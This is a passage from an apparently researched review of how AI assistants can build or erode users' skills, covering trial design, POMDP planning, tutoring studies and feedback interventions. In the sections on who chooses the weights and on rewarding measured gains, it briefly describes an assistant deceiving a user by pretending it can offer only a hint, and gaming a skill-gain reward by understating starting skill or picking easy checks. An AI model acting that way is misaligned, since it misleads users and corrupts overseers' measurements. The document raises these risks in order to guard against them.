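The later test has to come after a delay and use new problems. Trattner suggests one to two weeks, with longer follow-ups for tools that people use regularly. Delays of more than a week are still rare. Fan cites one trial, Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025), in which students with unrestricted chatbot access scored 11 percentage points below the control group on a surprise test after 45 days. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) shows why the delay matters for learner models. When mathematics exercises required students to aim for three correct answers in a row, more students did so, but the requirement alone did not improve their delayed test results. Adding an AI tutor produced marginally significant gains, mostly on material the students had practised.

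People can learn from an unaided check, so it can change the skill it measures. Trattner's protocol therefore gives the immediate check to a random part of each group and keeps the rest for the delayed test. Trattner also warns against treating a non-significant difference as proof of no difference. Researchers should decide in advance what range of differences would count as practically equal, then check whether the whole interval for the difference falls within it. The hint group in Bastani and colleagues' trial had no detectable deficit, but that alone doesn't establish that hints are as good as practice.

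For the programmer's assistant, such a trial could recruit users who agree to change how they work on one kind of bug for a few months. The assistant would randomly assign each user to get finished fixes, get hints, or fix the bugs alone. Everyone would fix a new bug of that kind unaided at the start, and another several weeks after those months ended. The differences between the groups would show how much each kind of help teaches compared with practice alone, and the change between each user's two unaided fixes would show whether their skill had declined.

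The trial would have to be large. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which are smaller than those in most published experiments. By the usual formula, detecting a difference of 0.2 between two groups takes about 400 people in each, and detecting 0.1 takes about 1,600. A company whose assistant has millions of users could recruit that many volunteers more easily than a university laboratory could. Keeping them to the end would be harder, because the people who have come to depend most on the assistant are probably the most likely to skip a test without it. Losing them would make the help look less harmful than it was.

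## Choosing how much to help when the choice changes the user's skill

Even an assistant that could estimate the programmer's skill, and predict how each kind of help would change it, would need a rule for choosing the help. Decision theorists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the decision maker can't see everything that matters. "Markov" means that the present state contains all the information from the past that bears on the future. For the assistant, the problem has these parts:

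- The state is the task at hand, which the assistant can see, and the user's unaided skill, which it can't.
- The actions are doing the task, giving a hint, explaining, and waiting while the user tries.
- The transition and observation models give the likely effect of each action on her skill and on what she does next.
- The reward is success on the present task plus a weight times her later unaided success.

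The assistant's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible levels of the user's skill. The assistant chooses each action based on its current belief, and a full solution, or policy, specifies an action for every possible belief.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) uses this framework for simulated users with imperfect memory. The user sees an object in one room of a maze and has to remember it to pick the right exit. After observing fewer than 100 steps, the method can estimate how badly a user's memory decays. An assistant can then choose between telling the user where to go and just reminding her of what she saw. This resembles the choice between a fix and a hint, except that the user's memory limit doesn't change, so direct advice can't make her memory worse.

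Models of AI assistance often hold the person fixed in this way. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft when only the human knows the plan. They first fixed a model of how the human behaves and then searched for the assistant's best response to it. The simulated human completed 80% of the house in 158 building actions with the assistant, compared with 71% in 200 actions without it. The reward depends only on progress towards the finished house, so an assistant that left its user unable to build the next one would score just as well. Holding the person fixed is a reasonable simplification for one house, but not for a year of fixing bugs, during which the user's skill can change.

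### A fix or a hint

Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the programmer has mastered time-zone bugs at 0.30. It can fix today's bug or give her a hint, with these invented effects:

| | Success today | Chance of teaching her the skill if she lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | 99% | 2% |
| Hint | 75% | 15% |

With the skill, she would fix a later bug alone 90% of the time, and without it 30% of the time.

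The hint lowers today's chance of success by 0.24. It raises the chance that she will have the skill afterwards by 0.70 × (0.15 − 0.02), or 0.091, because only a user who lacks the skill can gain it. Mastery adds 0.60 to her chance of success on each later unaided bug, so the hint adds 0.091 × 0.60, or about 0.055, to each one. The break-even point is therefore

0.24 / 0.0546 ≈ 4.4 later unaided bugs

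If all bugs matter equally, the assistant should give the hint when she expects to face at least five more of them alone. Changing one assumption at a time moves this number:

| Assumption | Later unaided bugs needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 5 |
| Today's bug matters three times as much as a later one | 14 |
| Each bug counts 10% less than the one before | 7 |
| Each bug counts 20% less than the one before | No number is enough |
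| She has a 10% chance of learning the skill from each later bug anyway | 6 |
| The hint teaches with probability 0.10 | 8 |
| The hint teaches with probability 0.05 | 20 |

A release deadline makes today's bug more important, which favours the fix. Her leaving the project soon also favours the fix. If she meets one such bug a week and leaves in a month, she has about four left, too few to justify the hint. With 20% discounting, all future bugs together count for only as much as four bugs today, so the assistant should never give the hint, however long she stays.

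Her current skill has only a modest effect here. Suppose that hints lead to success for 96% of people with the skill and 66% of people without it, which gives the 75% above. If the assistant's estimate of her mastery were 0.90 instead of 0.30, she would need eight later bugs instead of five. She has less to learn from the hint, but she is also more likely to succeed with it, and the two effects nearly cancel. An error in the estimate of how much the hint teaches would change the result much more, and the trials of AI help leave that quantity very uncertain.

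### What an attempt reveals

Letting the programmer try first also gives the best evidence of her skill. Before accounting for learning, succeeding without help would raise the estimate of her skill from 0.30 to 0.56, and failing would lower it to 0.06. Succeeding after a hint would raise it only to 0.38.

Information is worth having only if it could change what the assistant does next. Suppose a fixed bug is worth an hour of the programmer's time, and the assistant can offer an 18-minute explanation that teaches the skill with probability 0.40. She expects to face two more bugs without help. If the assistant estimates a 0.30 probability that she already has the skill, the explanation should save her about 20 minutes, slightly more than it takes. If she tries the bug first and succeeds, the expected saving falls to 13 minutes and the assistant should skip the explanation. If she fails, it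 rises to 27 minutes. On average, knowing the result before deciding is worth about two and a half minutes. The attempt may also fix the bug or teach her something, but its value as a test alone would not justify a long wait.

People who teach seem to like asking questions for their own sake. In the two experiments of *Ask or Tell*, participants taught a student to build a tower of coloured blocks and had to balance questions against instructions. The paper compared them with a program optimised to solve the same problem, modelled as a POMDP. The participants favoured asking questions and establishing common ground, even at an economic cost. If people dislike being taught by someone who hasn't found out what they know, a reward that counts only successes omits something they care about. But an assistant that copied this habit could easily ask a busy user too many questions.

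### The assistance dilemma

Researchers on tutoring systems faced this choice well before language models. Koedinger and Aleven (2007) named it the assistance dilemma, the problem of how to balance giving information against withholding it. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) describes how help can save time and reduce frustration but lead to shallow learning, while withholding help can encourage students to learn for themselves but waste their time. *Assistance dilemma*, a page by the research centre LearnLab, connects the problem to the long dispute between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery. It proposes to settle the question by measurement, fitting parameters that give the best level of help for a given goal and state of knowledge.

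The studies that Maniktala and colleagues review suggest that a moderate amount of help is often best. In a chemistry tutor, students learned more with moderate help than with either worked examples or no tutoring. Students using Ueno and Miyazawa's programming tutor learned most when it chose hints that gave them a predicted 50% chance of success. An assistant could follow this simple rule with any learner model that accounts for help. But the rule ignores the consequences of failing today, which matter little in an exercise but a lot in a release. In the example above, moving from a 75% hint to a 50% one would roughly double the expected loss from helping less, from 0.24 to 0.49 of a fixed bug.

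A tutor can also decide when to help by watching for signs that a student is struggling. Deep Thought, the logic tutor that Maniktala and colleagues use, allows one quick, inefficient step, because guessing and checking can be a sensible strategy. It treats a second such step in a row as a sign that the student needs help. Students who received hints under this rule did better on a later test than students who could only request them. The rule doesn't require a forecast of the student's skill next month, but it does require a record of each step, which a pasted error message doesn't contain.

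### Planning over a learner model

A planner replaces such rules with a search. For each action, it lists the user's possible responses, updates its belief for each one, and repeats the process from there. It then works backwards from the end, averaging over responses and choosing the best action at each point. With four actions and two possible responses, each step multiplies the number of branches by eight, so looking ten steps ahead means considering more than a billion sequences. Exact planning is impractical for most POMDPs, so planners look only a few steps ahead or sample some of the branches.

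*Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to teaching and compared plans that assumed different models of the learner. It found that planning could speed up people's learning relative to a baseline in two concept-learning tasks. *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (Brückner and Nioche, 2020) later replicated part of the model. The concept-learning tasks were much simpler than debugging, and the teacher had only one aim. A general-purpose assistant would have to plan for both fixing the bug and the user's skill.

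Another approach uses no model of the learner. A bandit algorithm tries several actions, records the results, and gradually favours those that work best. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, used one to choose what help to give students after a wrong answer on each question. They assessed 43,000 forms of help, such as individual hints, and found trade-offs between policies optimised for different outcomes, so someone still has to choose which outcome to optimise. An AI assistant would also have few cases to compare, because its users rarely ask exactly the same question.

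### When the learner model is wrong

A planner finds the best policy for the learner in its model, who may differ from the real one. If a developer then tests the policy on simulated learners from the same model, the results will look good whether or not the model is right. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) addresses this by also testing each policy on other learner models. The best policy under one model can be no better than the alternatives under another. In case studies of a fractions tutor and a concept-learning task, the method could identify both policies likely to help real students and policies likely to fail with them.

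As an example, suppose the AI can give the programmer either a fix or a hint for today's bug, and the programmer expects to face eight later bugs without help. The table gives the expected number of successes across all nine bugs under three invented learner models.

| Learner model | Fix | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Original (hint teaches 15%, fix 2%) | 4.90 | 5.09 |
| She skims hints (hint 5%, fix 2%) | 4.90 | 4.76 |
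| She studies finished fixes (hint 15%, fix 10%) | 5.17 | 5.09 |

A developer who considered only the original model would choose the hint, which is the worse choice under both of the others. If every plausible model led to the same action, the developer could adopt it with some confidence. Here the models lead to different choices, so the developer should run a trial or let the programmer choose. The equations for fading skill give different answers even about whether experts or beginners lose more, so a policy derived from only one of them deserves little trust. Comparing models can still fail if all the models in the table share a mistake, such as assuming that one hint affects only one skill.

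### An algorithm that decides what a doctor sees

Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, worked out the best policy exactly for a simpler kind of help. A doctor predicts a patient's risk of infection from test results. An algorithm knows better than the doctor how much weight each test deserves, but the doctor makes the prediction, so the algorithm can only choose which tests to run. Let a be a test's true weight and h the weight the doctor gives it. Leaving the test out adds a² to the expected squared error, while including it adds (a − h)². The value of showing it is therefore

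a² − (a − h)²

The formula contains the paper's first trade-off, between how informative a test is (a²) and how badly the doctor misreads it ((a − h)²). In one example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overrates it so much that seeing the result makes the doctor's prediction worse. For a single patient, the algorithm should show only tests 2 and 3.

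The second trade-off appears when the doctor learns from experience. Suppose using a test once is enough to learn its true weight:

| Tests shown | Error, first patient | Error, each later patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.0925 | 0.09 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 |

Showing all three produces more error at first, but by the third patient its total error is lower (0.2525 against 0.2725). If the algorithm gives each patient δ times the weight of the previous one, where δ is a patience parameter, showing all three is better whenever δ is above 0.64.

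Noti and colleagues prove three main results, which hold for any learner whose errors shrink towards zero with practice:

- The algorithm can always do best by showing the same set of tests every time.
- A more patient algorithm chooses more informative tests, and a patient enough one chooses the most informative set allowed.
- The algorithm also chooses more informative tests for people who learn faster.

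The proof of the first result relies on the fact that if it is worth switching to a harder test tomorrow, it is at least as good either to switch today or never to switch. The algorithm can therefore give each test a single long-run value, sort the tests, and take the best ones, without searching through endless sequences of lessons.

This result would not carry over directly to the programmer because it assumes that cases differ only in how far in the future they are. Her bugs also differ in urgency, so her assistant may do best to fix a bug before a release and give a hint the week after. The model also assumes that the doctor never forgets. If the algorithm stops showing a test, the doctor's understanding of it stays the same, so the model accounts for missed practice but not for the erosion of existing skill.

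One concern with the result about fast learners is that an algorithm that misclassifies a doctor as a slow learner may never show the harder test, and so never collect the evidence that could correct the error. Noti and colleagues show that modest errors in the algorithm's model cause limited losses, because such errors change the choice only between tests of similar value. But the total loss can grow with the number of cases, and part of that loss is that the doctor learns less.

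### If the assistant is always available

For many skills, probably including the syntax for converting time zones, there is no point in considering how help changes the user's skill. If the programmer will always have an assistant, she will face no later bugs unaided, and by the arithmetic above the assistant should always give her the fix.

Outages, the usual reason given for preserving a skill, are a strong reason mainly when failing during one would do great damage. If the assistant is unavailable for 1% of her bugs, she needs about 440 future bugs to get 4.4 unaided ones, which takes more than eight years at one a week. For an ordinary task, she would lose less by waiting for the service to return. But if a bug left unfixed during an outage would do 50 times the usual damage, she needs only about nine future bugs. Outages therefore give a company good reason to preserve the skills of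 the few people who handle emergencies, but not everyone's.

Skill is useful even when the assistant is present, because the programmer can use it to check the assistant's work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant's fix is wrong 1% of the time, and that she would notice 80% of the wrong fixes with the skill and 20% without it. Mastery then prevents six failures in every thousand bugs. At that rate, she again has to face about 440 bugs before the hint is worthwhile, unless an undetected error does far more harm than an ordinary one. This argument weakens over time for tasks that a program can check, because better AI makes errors rarer. It also covers only the skill of spotting a bad fix, which may differ from the skill of writing a good one.

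The case is stronger for skills that support other skills. Reasoning about time zones may help the programmer design a booking system or notice that a request to her assistant is ambiguous. A planner that counted only later time-zone bugs would leave out these uses, and adding them could easily bring the total above five. But the developer would need evidence that the skill transfers. Without that requirement, one could defend any exercise by saying that it trains the mind. Others may also depend on the programmer's skill, such as a junior colleague who learns from her or a hospital that relies on her software.

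In Noti and colleagues' doctor example, the algorithm is always available, and its reward counts only the accuracy of the decisions it makes jointly with the doctor. Teaching the doctor still increases that reward, because she makes the final judgement and can use better information when she knows more. Wherever law or custom leaves the decision to a person, that person's skill affects the result with AI help as well as without it.

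### Who chooses the weights

The assistant could learn from data that a hint lowers the user's chance of success today by 24 percentage points and raises it by about five on each later unaided attempt. Whether the hint is worth giving depends on which skills matter and how far ahead to look, and people with different interests will judge this differently. In Noti and colleagues' model, the organisation that deploys the algorithm decides how much weight it gives to future results. In Caosun and Aral's work, a manager who expects to leave in three years chooses more AI use than a worker planning a ten-year career. The assistant's developer also has a stake, since a user who can't work without the product is less likely to cancel it.

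The programmer should normally set the weights for her own skills, because she bears most of the consequences. She might want to become good at databases and never think about time zones again, so each skill needs its own weight, and she must be able to set it to zero. An employer can reasonably require some skills, such as handling an outage, but it should say so openly and accept slower work. If a manager sets the assistant to give hints but still judges her by the number of bugs she closes, her evaluation suffers because she is working more slowly to learn skills that protect the company.

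People misjudge how much they have learned, and someone with a bug in front of her may always prefer the fix today and regret it in a year. This is a stronger argument for better information and voluntary commitments than for overruling her by teaching her secretly. On a quiet day, she could tell the assistant to let her try time-zone bugs for ten minutes before helping, and keep the right to cancel the arrangement at any time. If she asks for a fix and the assistant pretends that it can offer only a hint, she can't plan her work, and she loses a reason to trust its other answers. Always giving the fix amounts to giving her future skill a weight of zero, so it isn't a neutral default either, and most users will probably never change it.

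Teaching the user may also harm other people. In the three-test example, the patient policy gives the first patient a much less accurate prediction so that later patients can have better ones. Noti and colleagues find it hard to say whether an algorithm that adapts its choices to a person's understanding is simplifying the problem or manipulating that person. They object more when it leads a doctor to order costly or invasive tests that are less informative than the alternatives. The same concern applies when teaching a doctor makes a patient's care worse. Hospitals already accept some of this harm when they train doctors, but they supervise the trainees, and an assistant that teaches on live cases would need a comparable safeguard.

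### Rewarding measured gains

A developer who wants to reward the assistant for building skill would have to use a measured gain, such as the score on a later unaided check minus the starting estimate. Training would then favour anything that raises this number, including changes that teach nothing. If the assistant also sets the starting estimate, recording 0.20 for a user whose true level is 0.50 adds 0.30 to her apparent gain. An easy final check also inflates the gain. With mastery at 0.30, the programmer has a 48% chance of fixing an ordinary bug alone. If the final check uses an easy bug that 98% of people with the skill and 80% of people without it can fix, her chance rises to 85% without any learning, an apparent gain of 37 points.

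The starting estimate is the easier problem. A user's skill before the help is the same whichever kind of help the assistant chooses, so subtracting it can't change which choice is best. The developer can therefore reward only the later unaided score. To compare whole policies, the developer can assign users to them at random instead of relying on the assistant's estimates.

To prevent easy checks, someone other than the assistant's trainers should choose the tasks at random from a pool whose difficulty they have measured on people working alone, and the assistant should not see the tasks in advance. As in a trial, the check should come after a delay, and the developer has to follow up the people who skip it. Otherwise a policy could score well by discouraging weak users from taking the check. The reward should also penalise the time the user spends, or training will favour a policy that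 makes her practise far more than she wants to.

Even with these protections, a user's lucky guess could reward the wrong kind of help. A developer would do better to use the checks to compare a few policies across thousands of users than to let the assistant adjust its teaching to each person's latest result.

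## Tests of assistants designed to build or preserve skill

Researchers have compared several ways of helping people with a task while also building their unaided skill, but only on tens or hundreds of people. Most of the assistants they tested don't explicitly estimate the user's skill and instead rely on something easier to observe, such as how serious a mistake the user is about to make or how often they ask for a complete answer.

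### Sharing the controls

When a person and a machine share control of an aircraft or car, the machine can correct each action as the person makes it. This keeps a learner safe, but she may not notice the corrections and may think she made a good landing on her own.

*Fake It till You Make It* (Bragg and Brunskill, 2019) proposed an assistant that corrects only some mistakes. Its algorithm, Stochastic Q Bumpers, uses the Q-value of an action, which is the total reward a pilot can expect from taking that action now and flying as well as possible afterwards.

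cost of a mistake = Q(expert's action) − Q(learner's action)

If the loss from a learner's mistake is below a threshold, the learner's action goes ahead. Above the threshold, the assistant may substitute the expert's action, with a probability proportional to the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 10 points and each point lost adds one percentage point to the probability. The assistant then never corrects a 5-point mistake, but corrects a 30-point mistake 30% of the time and a 90-point mistake 90% of the time.

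The learner therefore sees the consequences of her small mistakes and of some larger ones. As she improves, her mistakes become less serious and the corrections rarer, so the help fades without any estimate of her skill. The programmer's assistant could similarly let a clumsy but harmless fix stand and step in before she deletes customer data.

But the algorithm needs nearly exact values for every action, which are available in a flight simulator but not for most requests to an AI assistant. It also assumes that the learner uses Q-learning, adjusting its estimate of each action's value after seeing the reward. People may learn quite differently. Bragg and Brunskill report much better learning with a high level of support in several domains, including a complex flight-control task. Their learners were presumably simulated, because Srivastava and colleagues describe their later driving studies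 as the first, to their knowledge, to test a planner of this kind on people.

Srivastava and colleagues' method, Proximal State Nudging, needs neither assumption. Its planner samples a few possible paths, scores each by a weighted sum of task reward and average learnability, and takes the first action of the highest-scoring path. Learnability is the gap between how well the learner would do with assistance and without it. It is low when the task is so easy or so hard for her that assistance makes little difference. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks they can do with help but not yet alone.

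The method also gives the learner more control where learnability is high. It rescales learnability to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the machine's usual share of control by (1 − learnability). If the machine normally has 80% and learnability is 0.75, its share drops to 20%.

Srivastava and colleagues first tested Proximal State Nudging on simulated students learning a simple spacecraft-landing game. The students learned through a form of Q-learning, so the test met the assumptions of Stochastic Q Bumpers. After 300 attempts, students who had practised with Proximal State Nudging performed significantly better alone than those who had practised with Stochastic Q Bumpers or with no help. Assisted performance was about the same under the two methods. Proximal State Nudging does not use a model of skill, but it still needs unaided tests to keep its learnability scores current. In this experiment,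 it measured each student with and without help every 30 attempts.

### The driving studies

Each of the two human studies divided 30 people equally among Proximal State Nudging, standard shared control and practice alone. Under standard shared control, the machine had an 80% share of control throughout. In the racing study, participants drove two unaided laps of a simulated track, two practice laps and two more unaided laps. In the parking study, they made two unaided attempts, four practice attempts, and then two unaided attempts from a familiar starting angle and two from an unfamiliar one.

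| Result of Proximal State Nudging | Compared with standard shared control | Compared with practice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: improvement in unaided lap time | About 5 times as large | Smaller |
| Racing: collisions during practice | Both low | Fewer than half as many |
| Parking: unaided improvement from an unfamiliar angle | Over 7 times as large | Larger |
| Parking: collisions during practice | More | Fewer than 60% as many |

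The ratios of five and seven are large partly because the comparison is weak. People learn little about driving while a machine does most of it, and dividing by a tiny improvement gives a large ratio. For example, improvements of 7 seconds and 1 second give the same ratio as improvements of 0.7 and 0.1 seconds. Most of the differences from the familiar parking angle were not statistically significant.

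The researchers asked participants to minimise lap time, and people who practised alone improved their lap times significantly more than those who used the new method. Users of the new method improved more in smoothness and in how closely they followed an expert's path. The best argument for the method is that it produced much of the benefit of practice with far fewer crashes, which would matter more on a real road than in a simulator.

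The studies don't show that the method can adapt to an individual's skill. Srivastava and colleagues calculated learnability in advance from other novices' data, including 272 parking attempts by 17 people, and kept it fixed during the session. The racing planner could respond to the car's position and speed but had no record of the driver's abilities. In the parking study, task reward was constant, so the planner simply chose the starting position with the highest learnability.

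Proximal State Nudging is nevertheless a serious alternative to an explicit skill state, because a developer can use it without modelling how help changes learning. The developer does not have to choose between equations that make conflicting predictions about whether experts or beginners lose skill faster. However, the method uses the scaffolding effect to estimate where the teaching effect will be largest, and this estimate depends on what kind of help the assistant gives.

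Suppose the programmer can fix one bug alone 50% of the time and another, far beyond her ability, 5% of the time. With hints, her chances rise to 80% and 10%, so learnability is 30 points for the first bug and 5 for the second, which is a sensible ranking. If the assistant writes the whole fix and succeeds 99% of the time, learnability is 49 points for the first bug and 94 for the second, so the bug far beyond her ability wrongly ranks higher. These figures are invented, but any assistant that can do the whole task would create the same problem. Srivastava and colleagues suggest extending the method to AI-assisted coding, where the assistant could supply anything from a fragment of a line to a whole function. A developer who did so would need to calculate learnability from partial help. Learnability also doesn't predict how a year of delegation would change the programmer's skill.

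### A tutor with an explicit learner state

The tutor in *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (Yuh and Jain, 2026) is closer to the proposal. It teaches people to land a simulated four-rotor drone. Its learner state has three parts, each with three levels. The tutor infers the stage of learning from the drone's flight path, and learners rate their own confidence and mental workload. A transition model predicts how each part will change depending on whether automation shares the controls and whether the feedback is negative, neutral or positive in tone. The planner therefore chooses among six actions in each of 27 states.

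The reward combines three aims: confidence that matches performance, a workload that falls as performance rises, and progress to later stages of learning. After every ten attempts, the tutor shifts weight towards the aim that the learner is furthest from meeting. Suppose a learner's average score is 75 out of 100, her confidence is 70 and her workload is 40. Her confidence is 5 points below its target of 75, and her workload is 15 points above its target of 25. The tutor squares these gaps and feeds them into a steep exponential formula, which would give workload nearly all the weight that the two aims share.

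Forty people each made two unaided landings, 30 training attempts and five final unaided landings. Yuh and Jain then grouped them by the aim the tutor had weighted most heavily, with a fourth group for people whose main aim had changed. Final unaided scores differed between the groups (p = 0.013), and the people whose tutor had consistently emphasised workload did best. But the groups did not differ significantly in how much they had improved since their first two landings (p = 0.42), so the best group may have started out better. The tutor also set the weights partly from the learners' scores, so a relationship between the weights and later scores is unsurprising.

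Everyone used the adaptive tutor, so the study can't show whether it taught more than a fixed schedule would have. The tutor also has trouble separating skill from help, because it sets its weights from a person's average score over ten attempts, and automation may have shared the controls in as many as seven of them. A learner could appear to meet the performance target because the automation did much of the work in some landings.

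### Learning which advice to show

An AI that advises on decisions chooses what kind of help to give, and the person always gives the final answer. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used a log of earlier decisions to look for the best kind of advice. To build the log, they had 142 people make a series of decisions about prescribing exercise, with four possible kinds of assistance. A program chose among these at random, which avoids the selection problem. The four kinds included an explanation without a recommendation and advice that appeared only if the person asked for it.

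The researchers then applied Q-learning to the log. The state included the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition, a stable personality trait that describes how willing someone is to do demanding thinking that isn't required. The reward was a correct decision on the present case, correct answers to questions after the assistance ended, or a combination of the two. Each resulting policy chose the kind of assistance to suit the case and the person.

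Buçinca and colleagues tested the policies in two experiments, the first with 316 people and the second with another 964. In both, people made significantly better decisions when assisted by policies optimised for accuracy than by the alternatives, whether their need for cognition was high or low. In the smaller experiment, the policy optimised for learning led to more learning than the accuracy policy, but only among people with low need for cognition. The larger experiment did not replicate this result, so the evidence that the policy improves learning is weak.

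Buçinca and colleagues suggest two reasons why learning was harder to improve. The first is that the signal is weak. The algorithm can tell right after each decision whether the advice led to a correct answer, but any of the earlier advice might have contributed to a correct answer on a later question. If a person made 20 decisions, for example, the algorithm would have to work out how much each of its 20 choices contributed to her later score. The second reason is that none of the four kinds of assistance reliably improved learning. An algorithm can select the best kind available, but it can't make people learn from an explanation they don't think about. An assistant with a perfect estimate of the programmer's skill would be limited in the same way if none of its replies taught her much.

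The policies also showed that people with low need for cognition were unlikely to ask for advice offered on request. An assistant that helped only when asked would therefore in effect give these people no help.

### Hints before the student asks

The logic tutor Deep Thought offers hints that students have not requested. To decide when to offer one, it classifies each step of a proof by speed and efficiency. A step is slow if it takes longer than 75% of earlier students' steps on the problem. To judge efficiency, the tutor scores every stage of a proof by how often earlier students reached a short solution from there. A step is inefficient if it leaves the proof with a lower score than it had at the start.

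| | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | Expert-like | Strategic |
| Inefficient | Opportunistic if it stands alone, "far off" if it follows another quick, inefficient step | Futile |

Far-off and futile steps count as needing help. The predictor predicts them with two random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. One forest handles proofs that match the record of earlier students, and the other handles the rest. Maniktala and colleagues tuned both to miss as few struggling students as possible. In tests on past data, the first forest identified 90% of the steps that needed help, and the second identified 91%. Their AUCs were 0.83 and 0.62, so the second was much worse at distinguishing these steps from others and must have raised many false alarms.

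The predictor looks only one step ahead, so its developers could check each prediction almost immediately against what the student did.

In the first controlled study, 123 students did the tutor's exercises as homework and 111 finished. All could request hints in training, but only one group also received hints whenever the predictor forecast trouble. That group made an average of 16 far-off steps during training, compared with 25 in the other group. For the follow-up, Maniktala and colleagues analysed 73 students and used the corrected predictor, which halves the credit for progress made with a hint. If a hinted step raises a proof's score from 81 to 87, the predictor counts the new score as 84. They chose a half because a hint gives the next statement but leaves the student to work out how to derive it.

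Both studies ended with five harder problems without hints, although the tutor still pointed out misapplied rules:

| Final test | First study, predicted hints | First study, requested hints only | Follow-up, predicted hints | Follow-up, requested hints only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of proofs | Score of 0.71 | Score of 0.59 | 39 statements | 44 statements |
| Time | 18 min | 29 min | 31 min | 30 min |
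| Rules applied correctly | 71% | 68% | 76% | 71% |

The two studies found different benefits from predicted hints. In the first, students with the hints wrote more efficient proofs (p = 0.04) and finished much sooner (p < 0.01), but were not significantly more accurate. In the follow-up, they were more accurate (p = 0.04), but the difference in proof length fell just short of significance (p = 0.06) and they no longer finished sooner. The researchers had predicted shorter and faster proofs, so the follow-up's main evidence for the hints is that they shortened training by about half an hour without harming later performance.

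It is also unclear how much the predictor contributed. In the first study, students with predicted hints received 34 hints on average, and the others received 14. Maniktala and colleagues argue that timing matters more than quantity. They cite earlier terms, when the tutor gave frequent hints at random moments and students who received more of them took longer on the final test. But the tutor gave those hints on roughly a third or more of all steps, so students who needed more steps also received more hints, and their slower tests may reflect weaker skill. A better comparison would give another group as many hints as the predictor group received, but at random times.

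### Showing people how they use the assistant

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to influence how people used an assistant's help without changing the help itself. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones without AI. During practice, most had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if explicitly asked.

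After each problem, one group of participants received short feedback written by a language model. The feedback described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice in their understanding. A chart showed how the work had been divided between them and the assistant. The feedback did not tell them how much help to request next. A second group earned more points for using less help. A correct answer was worth 10 points with guidance or no AI, 5 if the assistant had supplied an intermediate result, and 1 if it had supplied the complete answer. A third group received both the feedback and the points.

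| Group | Correct in practice | Practice problems with a complete answer requested | Correct in unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | – | 65% |
| AI only | 77% | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 79% | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for less help | 74% | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 78% | 10% | 64% |

Across the groups with AI, feedback roughly halved the odds that a person requested a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct answer on the unaided test by about half (odds ratio 1.51). Both results passed the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had preregistered, but the two-sided 95% interval for the second odds ratio (0.98 to 2.33) just includes 1, which would mean no effect. Feedback did not reduce assisted performance during practice.

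Feedback seems to have worked mainly by interrupting the habit of requesting complete answers. With feedback, 38% of people requested at least one complete answer, about the same as the 39% with AI alone. After requesting one, people without feedback requested another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. The points scheme reduced use of the assistant in general, perhaps including its useful guidance, and did not improve unaided results.

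People who received the feedback changed how they used the assistant, but they did not get significantly better at predicting their test scores or at knowing which of their answers were right. The change in use is encouraging for a developer who wants a simple intervention, but this kind of feedback is no substitute for testing people's skill without the assistant.

The AI groups with feedback also did not clearly outperform people who had practised without AI. Pupils who received only hints from GPT-4 in the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues had similar results. In both studies, a change in design kept unaided performance close to that of people who had practised without AI, but the AI groups with feedback could still get a complete answer whenever they wanted one.

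This strongly challenges the idea that an assistant needs a skill model to protect users' learning. Maier and colleagues' system needed only a record of how much of each problem the assistant had done. The programmer's assistant could similarly tell her that it had found the faulty line in her last five time-zone bugs and offer to let her look for the next one. A skill estimate might still make such messages less annoying. Someone who has fixed dozens of these bugs alone, or has said she doesn't care about the skill, has little use for a reminder each time she delegates one.

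### How large the effects are, and for whom

Only two of these projects report unaided results that allow effect sizes to be compared directly. In Maier and colleagues' trial, the groups with feedback scored about 5.5 percentage points higher than the AI groups without it, or roughly 0.17 standard deviations. The first logic study found an advantage of 0.4 standard deviations in proof efficiency and 0.8 in time. In the follow-up, the reported averages imply advantages of about 0.5 standard deviations in both proof length and accuracy, and none in time.

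The larger effects don't show that predicted hints are better than feedback. The logic students had an hour or more of training on 15 problems, while the people learning fractions had ten short exercises. The comparison groups also received different kinds of help. The smaller logic studies gave less precise estimates, so they were more likely to find a large effect by chance.

This last problem is worse in the driving studies. With ten people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. If the true effect is smaller, results that reach significance will tend to exaggerate it. The ratios of five and seven can't be put on the same scale as the other results, but they are weaker evidence than their size suggests.

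All the tasks are also narrow ones that a computer can score, such as landing a drone or adding fractions. This scoring lets the logic tutor recognise an unproductive step and Stochastic Q Bumpers calculate how serious a mistake is. Much of what people ask an AI assistant to do, including writing and design, has no comparable score. Maier and colleagues' feedback would transfer most easily to such tasks because it needs only a judgement of who did the work.

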